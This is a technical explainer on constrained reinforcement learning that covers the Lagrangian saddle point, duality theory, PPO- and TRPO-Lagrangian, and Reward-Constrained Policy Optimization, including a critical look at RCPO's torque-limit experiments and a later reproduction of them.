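# PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and Reward-Constrained Policy Optimization as On-Policy Baselines

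## Constrained reinforcement learning and the two policy optimizers

PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and Reward-Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) are algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. Each trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, to collect as much reward as possible while keeping a separately measured cost, such as the number of collisions, under a preset limit. All three multiply the cost by a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, subtract the result from the reward, and adjust the weight during training. Researchers use them as baselines for comparison with new algorithms.

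PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian take part of their names from two general-purpose training methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Neither method originally included costs. The cost limit comes from older theory about constrained decision problems.

### Policies, returns and advantages

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a new state. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes those probabilities, and training changes the network's parameters θ. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

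The usual aim is to maximize the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* why policy updates rely on the advantage. A good update raises the probability of better-than-average actions, which have positive advantage, and lowers the probability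 of worse-than-average ones, which have negative advantage. The true values are unknown, so a second network, called the critic, learns to estimate them, and the policy network is called the actor.

### Adding a limit on cost

A Markov decision process is a problem of the kind just described, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the usual reference. With a single cost the problem reads:

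maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_C is the expected cost, accumulated over time like the return, and d is the cost limit. The value and advantage functions also have cost versions. A positive cost advantage means that an action has a higher expected cost than the policy's average in that state.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this framework as the standard one for safe exploration. It allows J_R and J_C to be discounted sums, undiscounted sums over a finite episode, or averages per step. The choice changes what d means. A cost of 0.025 at every step of a 1,000-step episode adds up to 25 without discounting, but only to about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. In OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the multiplier update takes the costs of whole episodes as input, according to the documentation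 page *Lagrangian Methods*. There, d should therefore be compared with the episodic cost, which is the undiscounted sum over an episode, averaged over the episodes in a batch.

The ordinary CMDP limit applies to average cost, so a policy with many low-cost episodes and a few very high-cost ones can satisfy it. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, such as a cap on the probability that an episode exceeds some cost, or on the mean cost of the worst share of outcomes.

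### The trouble with a fixed penalty

A designer could drop the constraint and train on a single reward, r − w·c, with a hand-picked weight w on the cost c. Any standard algorithm can optimize this reward, but w is hard to choose. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula turns a safety specification into the right weight, so no one can check the choice before training. If w is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. Even a weight that produces a safe final policy does not account for safety during training.

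Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, write that tuning such weights "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". The relation between a weight and the cost of the resulting policy is not simple, so each guess takes a training run to test. The best weight also differs strongly between tasks.

A fixed penalty is also a poor match for the many safety requirements that only set a limit. If up to 25 collisions are acceptable, reducing them from 20 to 10 has no safety value under the specification, but the penalty still rewards the agent for it, possibly at the expense of the task.

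Someone still has to write the cost function and choose the cost limit d, and critics say that constrained reinforcement learning merely moves the specification problem. Ray and colleagues reply that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" carries over from one task to the next, while a reward for assembling widgets does not, though they offer part of this reply as conjecture. A more modest argument for constraints is that d, unlike the penalty weight w, comes in units that a person can reason about, and this argument seems stronger.

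### The Lagrangian and its saddle point

The Lagrangian puts the constraint back into a single objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

It helps to imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the multiplier λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, J_C − d is positive, and the opponent can push L toward minus infinity by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_R. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the solution of the constrained problem:

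max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ)

Learning algorithms work in the reverse order. They fix λ, look for the policy that maximizes L, and then update λ. They do this because, for a fixed λ, the term λd is constant and the rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. The maximum of L over policies, as a function of λ, is the dual function. It is never below the constrained optimum, and the difference between its minimum and that optimum is the duality gap.

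A saddle point is a pair (π*, λ*) such that no other policy raises L at λ* and no other multiplier lowers L at π*. In any such pair, π* solves the constrained problem.

Vivek Borkar's 2005 actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs turned this into a learning procedure. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes the algorithm's central condition. The policy and critic change on a fast timescale and the multiplier on a slow one, so the policy has time to adapt to the current λ before λ moves much. The three baselines keep the general scheme, raising λ while the measured cost exceeds d and lowering it, never below zero, while the cost is under d.

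### Two policies and one limit

Suppose a delivery robot has only two policies. The safe one has return 10 and cost 5, the fast one has return 30 and cost 85, and the cost limit d is 25. The safe policy leaves 20 units of permitted cost unused, while the fast one exceeds the limit by 60.

The robot can do better by choosing its policy with a weighted coin toss before each episode. If it uses the fast policy with probability p, its expected cost is 5 + 80p and its expected return is 10 + 20p. The expected cost reaches the limit of 25 at p = 1/4, which gives an expected return of 15, the highest of any mixture within the limit.

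Moving from the safe policy to the fast one adds 20 units of return and 80 units of cost, so the multiplier that balances the two is λ* = 20/80 = 0.25. The table gives each policy's score, which is its return minus λ times its cost. The last column is the dual function, the higher of the two scores plus λd.

| λ | Safe policy | Fast policy | Higher score | Dual function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | fast | 30 |
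| 0.20 | 9 | 13 | fast | 18 |
| 0.25 | 8.75 | 8.75 | tie | 15 |
| 0.30 | 8.5 | 4.5 | safe | 16 |

The dual function is lowest at λ = 0.25, and its value there, 15, is the return of the best mixture. This λ is also the return gained per unit of extra permitted cost, so raising d from 25 to 26 raises the best return by 0.25. Spoor and colleagues use this slope to describe how restrictive a limit is in a given task.

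Maximizing the penalized objective with a fixed λ cannot single out the mixture that uses the fast policy a quarter of the time and has a cost of 25. At λ*, both policies and every mixture of them score 8.75. A slightly smaller λ gives the fast policy the highest score, with a cost of 85, and a slightly larger one gives the safe policy the highest score, with a cost of 5.

Only the other half of the saddle-point condition, that the opponent can't reduce L by changing λ, identifies the one-quarter mixture as the solution. The opponent would lower λ against the safe policy and raise it against the fast one. At the mixture, J_C − d is zero, so L stays at 15 for any λ.

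### Zero duality gap, and what it leaves open

Both calculations give 15 because the problem has zero duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that this is true of constrained reinforcement learning when rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy stays strictly within the limit. The result is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap.

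The proof replaces the policy with its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state-action pair. Return and cost are linear in this measure. The set of achievable measures is convex, so any weighted average of two policies' measures is the measure of some policy. Any two achievable combinations of return and cost can therefore be mixed, as the coin toss does for the robot, and the constrained problem becomes a linear program. Without mixing, the gap reappears because the robot's best policy within the limit returns 10, while the minimum of the dual function is still 15.

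The theorem covers the standard problem, with one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) analyzes a case where the transition probabilities can fall anywhere in a range and the policy must perform well under the worst of them. The duality gap is positive in that case, and it falls to zero when the range shrinks to a point.

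Even in the standard problem, zero duality gap does not mean that a neural network will find the solution, because the theorem covers all possible policies and a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss for a network that can approximate every policy to within an error ε. The bound is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the error by 100. They concede that most policy networks in the literature cannot approximate every policy this way, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a policy with one bell curve over steering angles cannot split its probability between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.

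Optimization is a separate obstacle because evaluating the dual function requires finding the best policy for each λ, and that search is non-convex in the network's parameters. The convergence proof assumes that the learning algorithm always gets within a fixed distance of the maximum. In a small grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, Paternain and colleagues compared an exact search for the best policy with a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update. The exact search practically eliminated the gap. The single steps reduced it more slowly, and in theory they reach only a neighborhood of zero. PPO and TRPO optimize better than a single gradient step, but they are also approximate.

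Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that ties between policies can ruin the Lagrangian method even in a natural problem. An agent moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the first two, and should otherwise spend as much as possible in the third. If both multipliers are below 1, the best response is to be in the third place as often as the rules of movement allow, which is half the time. If either exceeds 1, the agent should stay forever in the place with the larger multiplier. At λ*, both equal 1 and every policy earns the same, so maximizing the Lagrangian doesn't single out the correct policy, which chooses between the two available actions with equal probability at each step.

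They argue that such ties should be common. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often needs a stochastic policy. When it does, both kinds must be among the maximizers at λ*. When training alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, the policy in their example swings between extremes. Its behavior meets the constraints on average over time, although no single iterate does. Averaging all the policies would recover the optimum, but would require storing every network produced during training.

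How much this matters in practice depends on the task. If only one policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, the iterates approach it. The final network of a Lagrangian run, which is often the one evaluated, is a single iterate, so the convergence guarantee covers it only when the maximizer is unique.

### Estimating the advantage

Both optimizers need an estimate of the advantage at every step of the collected data. The standard tool is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman and colleagues. It starts from the one-step error of the critic:

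δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If the reward and the next state turn out better than the critic's estimate for the current state, δ_t is positive. GAE adds up these errors over the rest of the episode, with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ_GAE)δ_{t+1} + (γλ_GAE)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ_GAE is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier, although papers write both as λ. At λ_GAE = 0 the estimate is δ_t alone, which has little noise but is biased by the critic's errors. At λ_GAE = 1 the critic's later estimates cancel out, leaving the observed discounted return minus V(s_t). This estimate is free of the critic's bias but noisy, because it contains the randomness of every later step. Values in between trade bias against noise. With γ = 0.99 and λ_GAE = 0.95, the error ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.54.

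The same formula estimates the cost advantage if c_t replaces r_t and a cost critic replaces the reward critic. OmniSafe has separate discount factor and λ_GAE settings for costs.

### TRPO and PPO

TRPO, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced, collects data with the current policy π_old and then looks for new parameters θ that maximize a surrogate objective:

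E[ (π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · Â ]

The ratio reweights the old data, so an action that the new policy takes twice as often counts double. The surrogate does not account for the new policy visiting different states, so it is reliable only close to π_old. TRPO therefore limits each step by keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, at or below a bound δ. This δ is unrelated to the critic's error δ_t and was 0.01 in the paper's experiments.

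The theory behind TRPO calls for a penalty on the divergence instead of a limit. Schulman and colleagues used a limit because the theoretical coefficient made the steps tiny and they found it hard to choose a better one robustly. Fixed penalties on cost have the same problem. In their locomotion tests, a natural-gradient method with a fixed coefficient did well on the two easier tasks but, unlike TRPO, failed to find hopping and walking gaits that moved forward.

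To compute the step, TRPO replaces the surrogate with its gradient g and the divergence with a quadratic form whose matrix is F. The largest improvement within the bound is then:

θ_new − θ_old = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g

Inverting F for a large network would take too much computation. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the conjugate gradient method approximates F⁻¹g using only products of F with vectors, and a backtracking line search then shortens the step until the bound holds.

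PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), keeps the ratio and drops the matrix. Writing ρ_t for the ratio at step t, it maximizes the average of:

min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping affects only changes in the ratio that would otherwise raise the objective. With ε = 0.2 and an action with advantage +1, the objective stops growing once the new policy makes the action 1.2 times as likely as before. For an action with advantage −1, it stops growing once the ratio falls to 0.8. If the ratio for that action has instead risen to 1.3, the minimum is the unclipped value, −1.3, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

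*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipping as approximating a trust region without TRPO's second-order computation, though the approximation is loose. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping limits the incentive to move the policy but does not bound the probability ratio or the divergence, and that it does not guarantee safety. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian can optionally stop an update when the divergence grows too large. TRPO's bound is firmer, but it limits only how far the policy moves in one update, so a policy can stay within it and still exceed its cost limit.

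Neither formula depends on how Â is computed, so Â can be an advantage that includes cost. This is why OmniSafe can describe the Lagrangian versions as a minor change to TRPO and PPO.

### Learning only from fresh data

TRPO and PPO are on-policy methods, which means they learn only from data that the current or immediately preceding policy collected. PPO makes several passes over a batch and then discards it, because the ratios become less informative as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. A sample configuration in OmniSafe's documentation runs for 10 million steps in batches of 20,000, or 500 rounds of collecting and updating.

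The algorithm estimates cost from the latest batch, so the agent has to hit obstacles before the cost critic or the multiplier can respond. That may not matter in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues worry about training in the real world, where trying a dangerous action is itself harmful. With an adaptive multiplier, the designer doesn't have to search for w, but the agent can still exceed the limit during training. A large initial λ can reduce early violations, though OmniSafe warns that the agent may then end up with little reward.

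## Reward-constrained policy optimization: one critic trained on a penalized reward

RCPO is a more general method than PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which each modify one particular optimizer. It adds a cost limit to a reinforcement learning algorithm mostly by changing the reward. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced it in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) and tested it with two optimizers, one of them PPO. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019.

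Tessler and colleagues write that earlier constrained methods needed an explicit policy network and had to carry the violation signal back over a whole episode. Q-learning methods have no policy network because they choose actions from estimated values. Most actor-critic methods update after a fixed number of steps, often before the episode ends. Tessler and colleagues designed RCPO to work with both kinds of method.

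### Costs that a critic cannot learn

A critic can learn from short pieces of experience because the value of a state satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s_t) = E[ r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) ]

The right-hand side needs only one observed reward and the critic's own estimate for the next state. Many safety limits do not have this form. One example is a limit on the average torque of a robot's motors over an episode. If the robot uses 50% of the maximum torque after a single step at 20%, the average rises from 20% to 35%. After nine steps at 20%, the same action raises it only to 23%. The state contains joint positions and velocities but not the number of steps or the average so far, so a critic that receives only the state cannot predict how an action will change the average.

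The probability of a failure, such as a crash, at some point in the episode is a milder case. It satisfies a recursion, but one without a discount factor, so it does not fit into a critic with γ < 1.

RCPO handles this by working with two measures of cost. The designer's constraint, J_C(π) ≤ d, stays as it is and can involve any function of the whole episode. Alongside it, RCPO uses a cost for each step, c(s, a), and the expected discounted sum of these costs, called the guiding penalty:

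J_γ(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

In the torque example, J_C is the average torque over the episode and c is the torque at one step. The guiding penalty obeys the Bellman equation with the same γ as the reward, so RCPO can merge the two into a penalized reward:

r̂ = r − λc

Any critic that can learn from the reward r can also learn from the penalized reward r̂. The algorithm trains the actor and critic only on r̂, but it updates the multiplier λ using the original constraint, which it estimates by averaging over complete episodes (Monte Carlo sampling).

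This division keeps the discount factor from distorting the limit. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a crash at step 50 adds only about 0.61 to the guiding penalty at γ = 0.99. The crash still counts in full when the algorithm compares the failure rate with d, so λ keeps rising while that rate exceeds d, however late the crashes come.

### The algorithm, line by line

Tessler and colleagues give a template that fits any actor-critic method:

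1. The designer supplies the cost function, the limit d and three learning rates: η₁ for the multiplier, η₂ for the actor and η₃ for the critic, with η₁ < η₂ < η₃.
2. Training begins with untrained networks and λ = 0.
3. At each step of an episode, the agent samples an action from its policy and records the next state, the reward r_t and the cost c_t.
4. The algorithm computes a target for the critic, r_t − λc_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}), where V̂ is the critic's estimate of the penalized value.
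5. The critic takes a gradient step that reduces the squared difference between V̂(s_t) and the target.
6. The actor takes a gradient step that increases the penalized value.
7. The multiplier becomes λ + η₁(J_C − d), limited to the range from 0 to a maximum λ_max.

The printed template has s_t instead of s_{t+1} in the target, apparently by mistake, since the more detailed version for A2C uses s_{t+1}. A2C, or advantage actor-critic, is a simpler relative of PPO that takes plain gradient steps, without a probability ratio or clipping. In the A2C version, the actor's step raises the log-probability of an action in proportion to the observed penalized return minus V̂(s_t), an estimate of the penalized advantage. The multiplier changes only when an episode ends, because the constraint's value is unknown until then. The actor and critic may update many times in between.

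PPO needs only one change, in the critic's error that generalized advantage estimation adds up:

δ_t = r_t − λc_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

PPO's clipped objective can use the resulting advantage as it stands.

### Three learning speeds

RCPO adds a third timescale to Borkar's two-timescale scheme by updating the critic faster than the actor, so the critic's value estimates stay nearly correct for the current policy and multiplier.

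The convergence proof makes this precise with learning rates that shrink over time and meet three conditions. Each rate must sum to infinity, so the parameters can move as far as they need to. Its squares must have a finite sum, so the noise from sampling dies out. The ratio of each slower rate to the next faster one must go to zero. Rates of k^−0.6 for the critic, k^−0.8 for the actor and 1/k for the multiplier at update k would satisfy all three. After 100,000 updates, the actor's rate would be a tenth of the critic's, and the multiplier's a tenth of the actor's.

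*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a later algorithm whose convergence argument uses the same three speeds in the same order. In that algorithm, a network computes a different λ for each state.

Tessler and colleagues only partly followed the scheme in their experiments. On the simulated robots, the learning rates were 0.0003 for the actor, 0.00015 for the critic and 0.0000005 for the multiplier. The multiplier's rate was the lowest, as the scheme requires, but the critic's was half the actor's when it should have been the highest. The critic may still have kept up, because learning speed also depends on the size of the gradients. The researchers also decayed the multiplier's rate by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁹ per update to avoid oscillations, but a million updates would reduce it by only 0.1%.

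### When RCPO converges to a policy within the limit

According to Theorem 2 of the paper, RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that satisfies the original constraint if the learning rates meet the required conditions. The main assumption is that every local minimum of the guiding penalty satisfies the constraint. A local minimum is a setting of the policy network's parameters where no small change lowers the expected discounted cost.

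The proof treats the faster updates as already converged when analyzing the slower ones. For a fixed policy and multiplier, the critic converges to the penalized value. For a fixed multiplier, the actor then follows the gradient of that value until it reaches a stationary point. The multiplier λ keeps growing as long as the policy exceeds the limit. Once λ is large, the reward hardly matters, and the actor effectively minimizes the guiding penalty. It moves towards a local minimum of that penalty, and all such minima are assumed to lie within the limit, so λ eventually stops growing.

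Tessler and colleagues use the torque limit as their example. A policy that applies zero torque at every step meets any limit on average torque, and it minimizes both the average and the discounted sum. If gradient descent can reach this policy from any starting parameters, minimizing the guiding penalty can be relied on to lead to a policy that satisfies the original constraint.

The assumption can fail when costs come late. Suppose an agent can take a route with a cost of 1 at the start or a route with a cost of 5 after 200 steps. With a limit of 2 on the undiscounted cost, only the early-cost route is allowed. But at γ = 0.99, the late cost adds only about 0.67 to the guiding penalty, while the early cost adds 1. An agent that minimizes the guiding penalty therefore takes the forbidden route. The measured cost of 5 then raises λ, which makes the forbidden route even more attractive relative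 to the permitted one.

Without the assumption, the multiplier λ could grow without bound, so the algorithm needs the cap λ_max. In an earlier version of the paper, Tessler and colleagues assumed that the costs were convex and that the constraint shared a fixed point with the guiding penalty. For non-convex costs, they claimed in that version only that capping λ leads to some stationary point of the Lagrangian. In the example, that point is the forbidden route with λ at λ_max.

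Theorem 2 also doesn't guarantee how much reward the final policy earns. The earlier version called the result "near-optimal", but defined this as any policy that satisfies the constraint and has a value no higher than the optimum. Every policy within the limit meets that definition, including one that keeps a robot motionless. Paternain and colleagues' convergence result covers the return, but it assumes a nearly exact policy search. RCPO's theorem allows local gradient search, but guarantees only that the final policy satisfies the constraint.

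### A critic with a moving target

Actor-critic methods for safe reinforcement learning usually learn one critic for reward and another for cost, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. RCPO learns only one critic, so it needs one fewer network, but the critic's correct output depends on λ.

Suppose that, from some state, the policy's expected discounted reward is 100 and its expected discounted cost is 20. The penalized value is 90 when λ is 0.5 and 80 when λ is 1. If λ jumps from 0.5 to 1, a critic that was exactly right is suddenly wrong by 10, even though the policy and the environment have not changed. Separate critics would still be right at 100 and 20. (As long as all the critics are exact, one penalized critic and two separate ones give the same penalized value.)

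The error also affects the actor. Just after λ rises, the target r_t − λc_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) applies the new multiplier to the observed cost c_t, but V̂(s_{t+1}) still reflects the old multiplier for all later costs. An action that causes an immediate collision therefore gets the full new penalty, while one that leads to a collision ten steps later gets mostly the old one. Using more observed steps before relying on the critic reduces this problem but adds noise to the estimate.

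With RCPO's own settings, a single multiplier update has a tiny effect. If a simulated robot exceeds its torque limit by 10 percentage points, one update at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ raises λ by 5 × 10⁻⁸. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 the expected discounted cost is at most 100, and the correct penalized value shifts by no more than 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the convergence proofs rely on the multiplier λ changing more slowly than the policy. Many policy updates may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Because they wanted a multiplier that reacts quickly, they chose separate value estimates over RCPO's single one.

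*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar reason for using separate critics in SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy constrained method. Changes in the multipliers can quickly change the scale of a combined objective, whereas each separate critic only has to track changes in the agent's behavior. Neither argument shows that a single critic fails when λ changes slowly.

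Penalized rewards cause a further problem for methods that reuse old data. Tessler and colleagues discuss it for DQN, a Q-learning method that stores past steps in a memory. If the memory held penalized rewards, each would be computed with the λ in use when the agent collected it, and the critic would learn from an average of old multipliers. Their version of DQN stores reward and cost separately and combines them with the current λ each time it uses a stored step. On-policy methods such as PPO mostly avoid this problem because they discard their data, but the critic network still reflects earlier values of λ.

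### The rover

In the paper's smaller experiment, a rover crosses a grid from the top left corner to a goal in the top right corner, with rocks in the way. It receives a reward of −0.01 at every step, so shorter routes score higher. With probability 0.05, it moves to a random neighboring square instead of the one it chose. Hitting a rock ends the episode. The constraint limits the probability of a crash to 0.01 in one run and 0.5 in the other. The lower limit requires a wider detour around the rocks.

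In this task, λ sets how many extra steps the rover should take to avoid a crash. Tessler and colleagues started it at 0.6, rather than the template's 0, to shorten the early phase of training. At 0.6, ignoring discounting, a crash is penalized as much as 60 extra steps, so the rover should take at most 6 extra steps to lower the crash probability by 10 percentage points. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.000025. If λ changed once per episode and the crash rate stayed 10 percentage points above the limit, λ would take 40,000 episodes to rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

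"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" compares A2C with RCPO's guiding penalty against direct optimization of the Lagrangian, which penalizes the outcome of the whole episode. Because the direct method needs that outcome, each episode ran to its end before the networks were updated. The task gives noisy results, so training paused every 5,120 episodes to evaluate the agent over 1,024 more. At both constraint limits, RCPO learned faster and its results varied less.

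They attribute this to many actions being reversible. A rover that takes a wrong turn can go back, so an early move often has little effect on whether it crashes many steps later. Discounting reduces the blame placed on early moves, which removes noise from the learning signal. This explanation is plausible for the rover, but they did not test it separately. Discounting should help less when an early action does determine a late outcome, and in those cases the guiding penalty can also mislead the agent.

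### Torque limits on simulated robots

The larger experiment used PPO on six locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. To prolong motor life, the average torque had to stay below 25% of the maximum. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO, whose λ started at 0, with fixed penalties of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Each run lasted one million samples, and the scores come from the agent's behavior during training. The table gives average torque and reward for RCPO and three of the fixed penalties.

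| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
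| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

The fixed-penalty results support the paper's main practical point, that no single weight suits every task. At λ = 0.1, agents earned no reward on HalfCheetah, kept most of their reward on Ant, and lost most of it on Swimmer while still breaking the limit. Tessler and colleagues suggest that tasks with high rewards need larger penalties. Their results fit this poorly, because HalfCheetah's reward without a penalty was more than twice Ant's, yet it fell to zero at λ = 0.1.

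*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* describes RCPO's results as "feasible (or near feasible)" in all six tasks, whereas an earlier version of the paper called them all constraint-satisfying. Only Swimmer, Humanoid and Ant ended below the 25% limit. Walker2d exceeded it by 0.2 percentage points, Hopper by 1 and HalfCheetah by 1.7. Such small excesses may not matter for motor wear, but they do matter for the claim that, except in Walker2d, RCPO outperformed every fixed penalty that met the limit. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, RCPO earned more reward than the fixed-penalty runs at λ = 0.1 and λ = 100, but those runs stayed well within the limit, while RCPO exceeded it.

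RCPO failed more clearly on Walker2d, where it earned a reward of 591.6. The run at λ = 0.1 earned 823.5 and used only 13.6% torque. The run with no penalty also met the limit, at 24.6%, and earned 3364.1, more than five times as much as RCPO. An adaptive multiplier should fall back to zero when the limit does not restrict the agent, and the agent should then do about as well as it would without a penalty.

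RCPO met the limit in three tasks, and its result in Swimmer is the most convincing. It earned 72.7 there, compared with 11.7 for the only fixed penalty that also met the limit. In Ant, it beat the run at λ = 0.1 by just 19 points. The standard version of Ant gives one point for each step in which the ant stays in a healthy position, up to 1,000 per episode, so an ant can earn nearly 1,000 while hardly moving. RCPO also used only 15.2% torque in Ant, well below the limit.

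In Humanoid, RCPO was the only method below 25%, and its reward was close to that of the unpenalized run. The run at λ = 100 used more torque than the one at λ = 0, possibly because the guiding penalty can be lower for short episodes. An episode ends when the humanoid falls, and no further costs are added. At γ = 0.99, falling after 20 steps at 30% torque gives a guiding penalty of about 5.5, while walking for 1,000 steps at 10% gives about 10. The early fall has the lower guiding penalty, but only the long walk meets the limit on average torque, so the two measures of cost can conflict even in the paper's own example.

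Random variation makes all these comparisons less certain. With costs between 0 and 1, a penalty weight of 0.00001 can subtract at most 0.01 from the reward of a 1,000-step episode, so these runs trained on practically the same reward as those at λ = 0. Yet in Hopper the reward was 1768.2 at λ = 0.00001 and 2610.7 at λ = 0, a gap of about 840 points, which is three times RCPO's lead over the run at λ = 0.1. In Walker2d, torque was 28.4% in one case and 24.6% in the other, on opposite sides of the limit. Tessler and colleagues do not state how many random seeds they used.

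The choice of fixed penalties also favored the adaptive method, because none were between 0.00001 and 0.1. If the multiplier changed after every sample, as in the template, a constant excess of 10 percentage points would bring λ to 0.05 by the end of a run, within that gap. A fixed weight in that range might have done as well as RCPO, but a designer would still have needed several training runs to find it, which RCPO is supposed to make unnecessary.

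*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 reproduction in ICLR Blogposts, repeated only the HalfCheetah task and used a different PPO implementation. It reports results comparable to the original, with an agent that walked forward within the torque limit. With fixed penalties of 10 and 100, however, the robot applied no torque and did not move, much like the zero-torque policy in the theorem's example.

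However, the reproduction needed much larger multipliers. With λ fixed at 1, the robot still earned a reward of about 1,500 and used 39% torque, whereas a λ of 0.1 had been enough to stop it in the original experiment. One suggested explanation is that PPO's clipping weakens the effect of the penalty, but the original experiment also used PPO. To make λ grow fast enough, the reproduction used a higher learning rate for the multiplier than for the policy, the reverse of what the theorem requires. It also used a single rate for the actor and critic instead of separate ones.

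The code printed in the reproduction may also contain an error. Its multiplier update subtracts a variable named "constraint_lambda" from the measured cost, although the comment above it describes subtracting the limit. If that variable holds λ, as its name suggests, the update moves λ towards the average torque regardless of the limit. The successful run would then show that a moderate penalty can work in HalfCheetah, but would provide little evidence about RCPO's rule for finding one.

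## Separate value estimates for reward and cost

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian normally use one critic to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost, and apply λ only when they combine the two resulting advantages for the policy update. Because λ appears in neither critic's target, these critics don't have to adjust their outputs whenever λ changes, as RCPO's single critic does.

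### Two critics and two advantages

The reward critic V_r and the cost critic V_c receive the same state as input. Each has its own one-step error:

δ_r(t) = r_t + γ_r V_r(s_{t+1}) − V_r(s_t)

δ_c(t) = c_t + γ_c V_c(s_{t+1}) − V_c(s_t)

Generalized advantage estimation then adds up each series of errors to the end of the episode, with its own discount factor and its own λ_GAE:

A_r(t) = Σ_k (γ_r λ_GAE,r)^k δ_r(t+k)

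A_c(t) = Σ_k (γ_c λ_GAE,c)^k δ_c(t+k)

In both sums, k starts at 0.

Each critic learns by regression on its own returns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives a typical description of PPO-Lagrangian, in which two value networks each minimize the mean squared error against their own target. In OmniSafe, the usual target is the critic's earlier estimate plus the new advantage, and one alternative is the observed discounted sum of rewards or costs.

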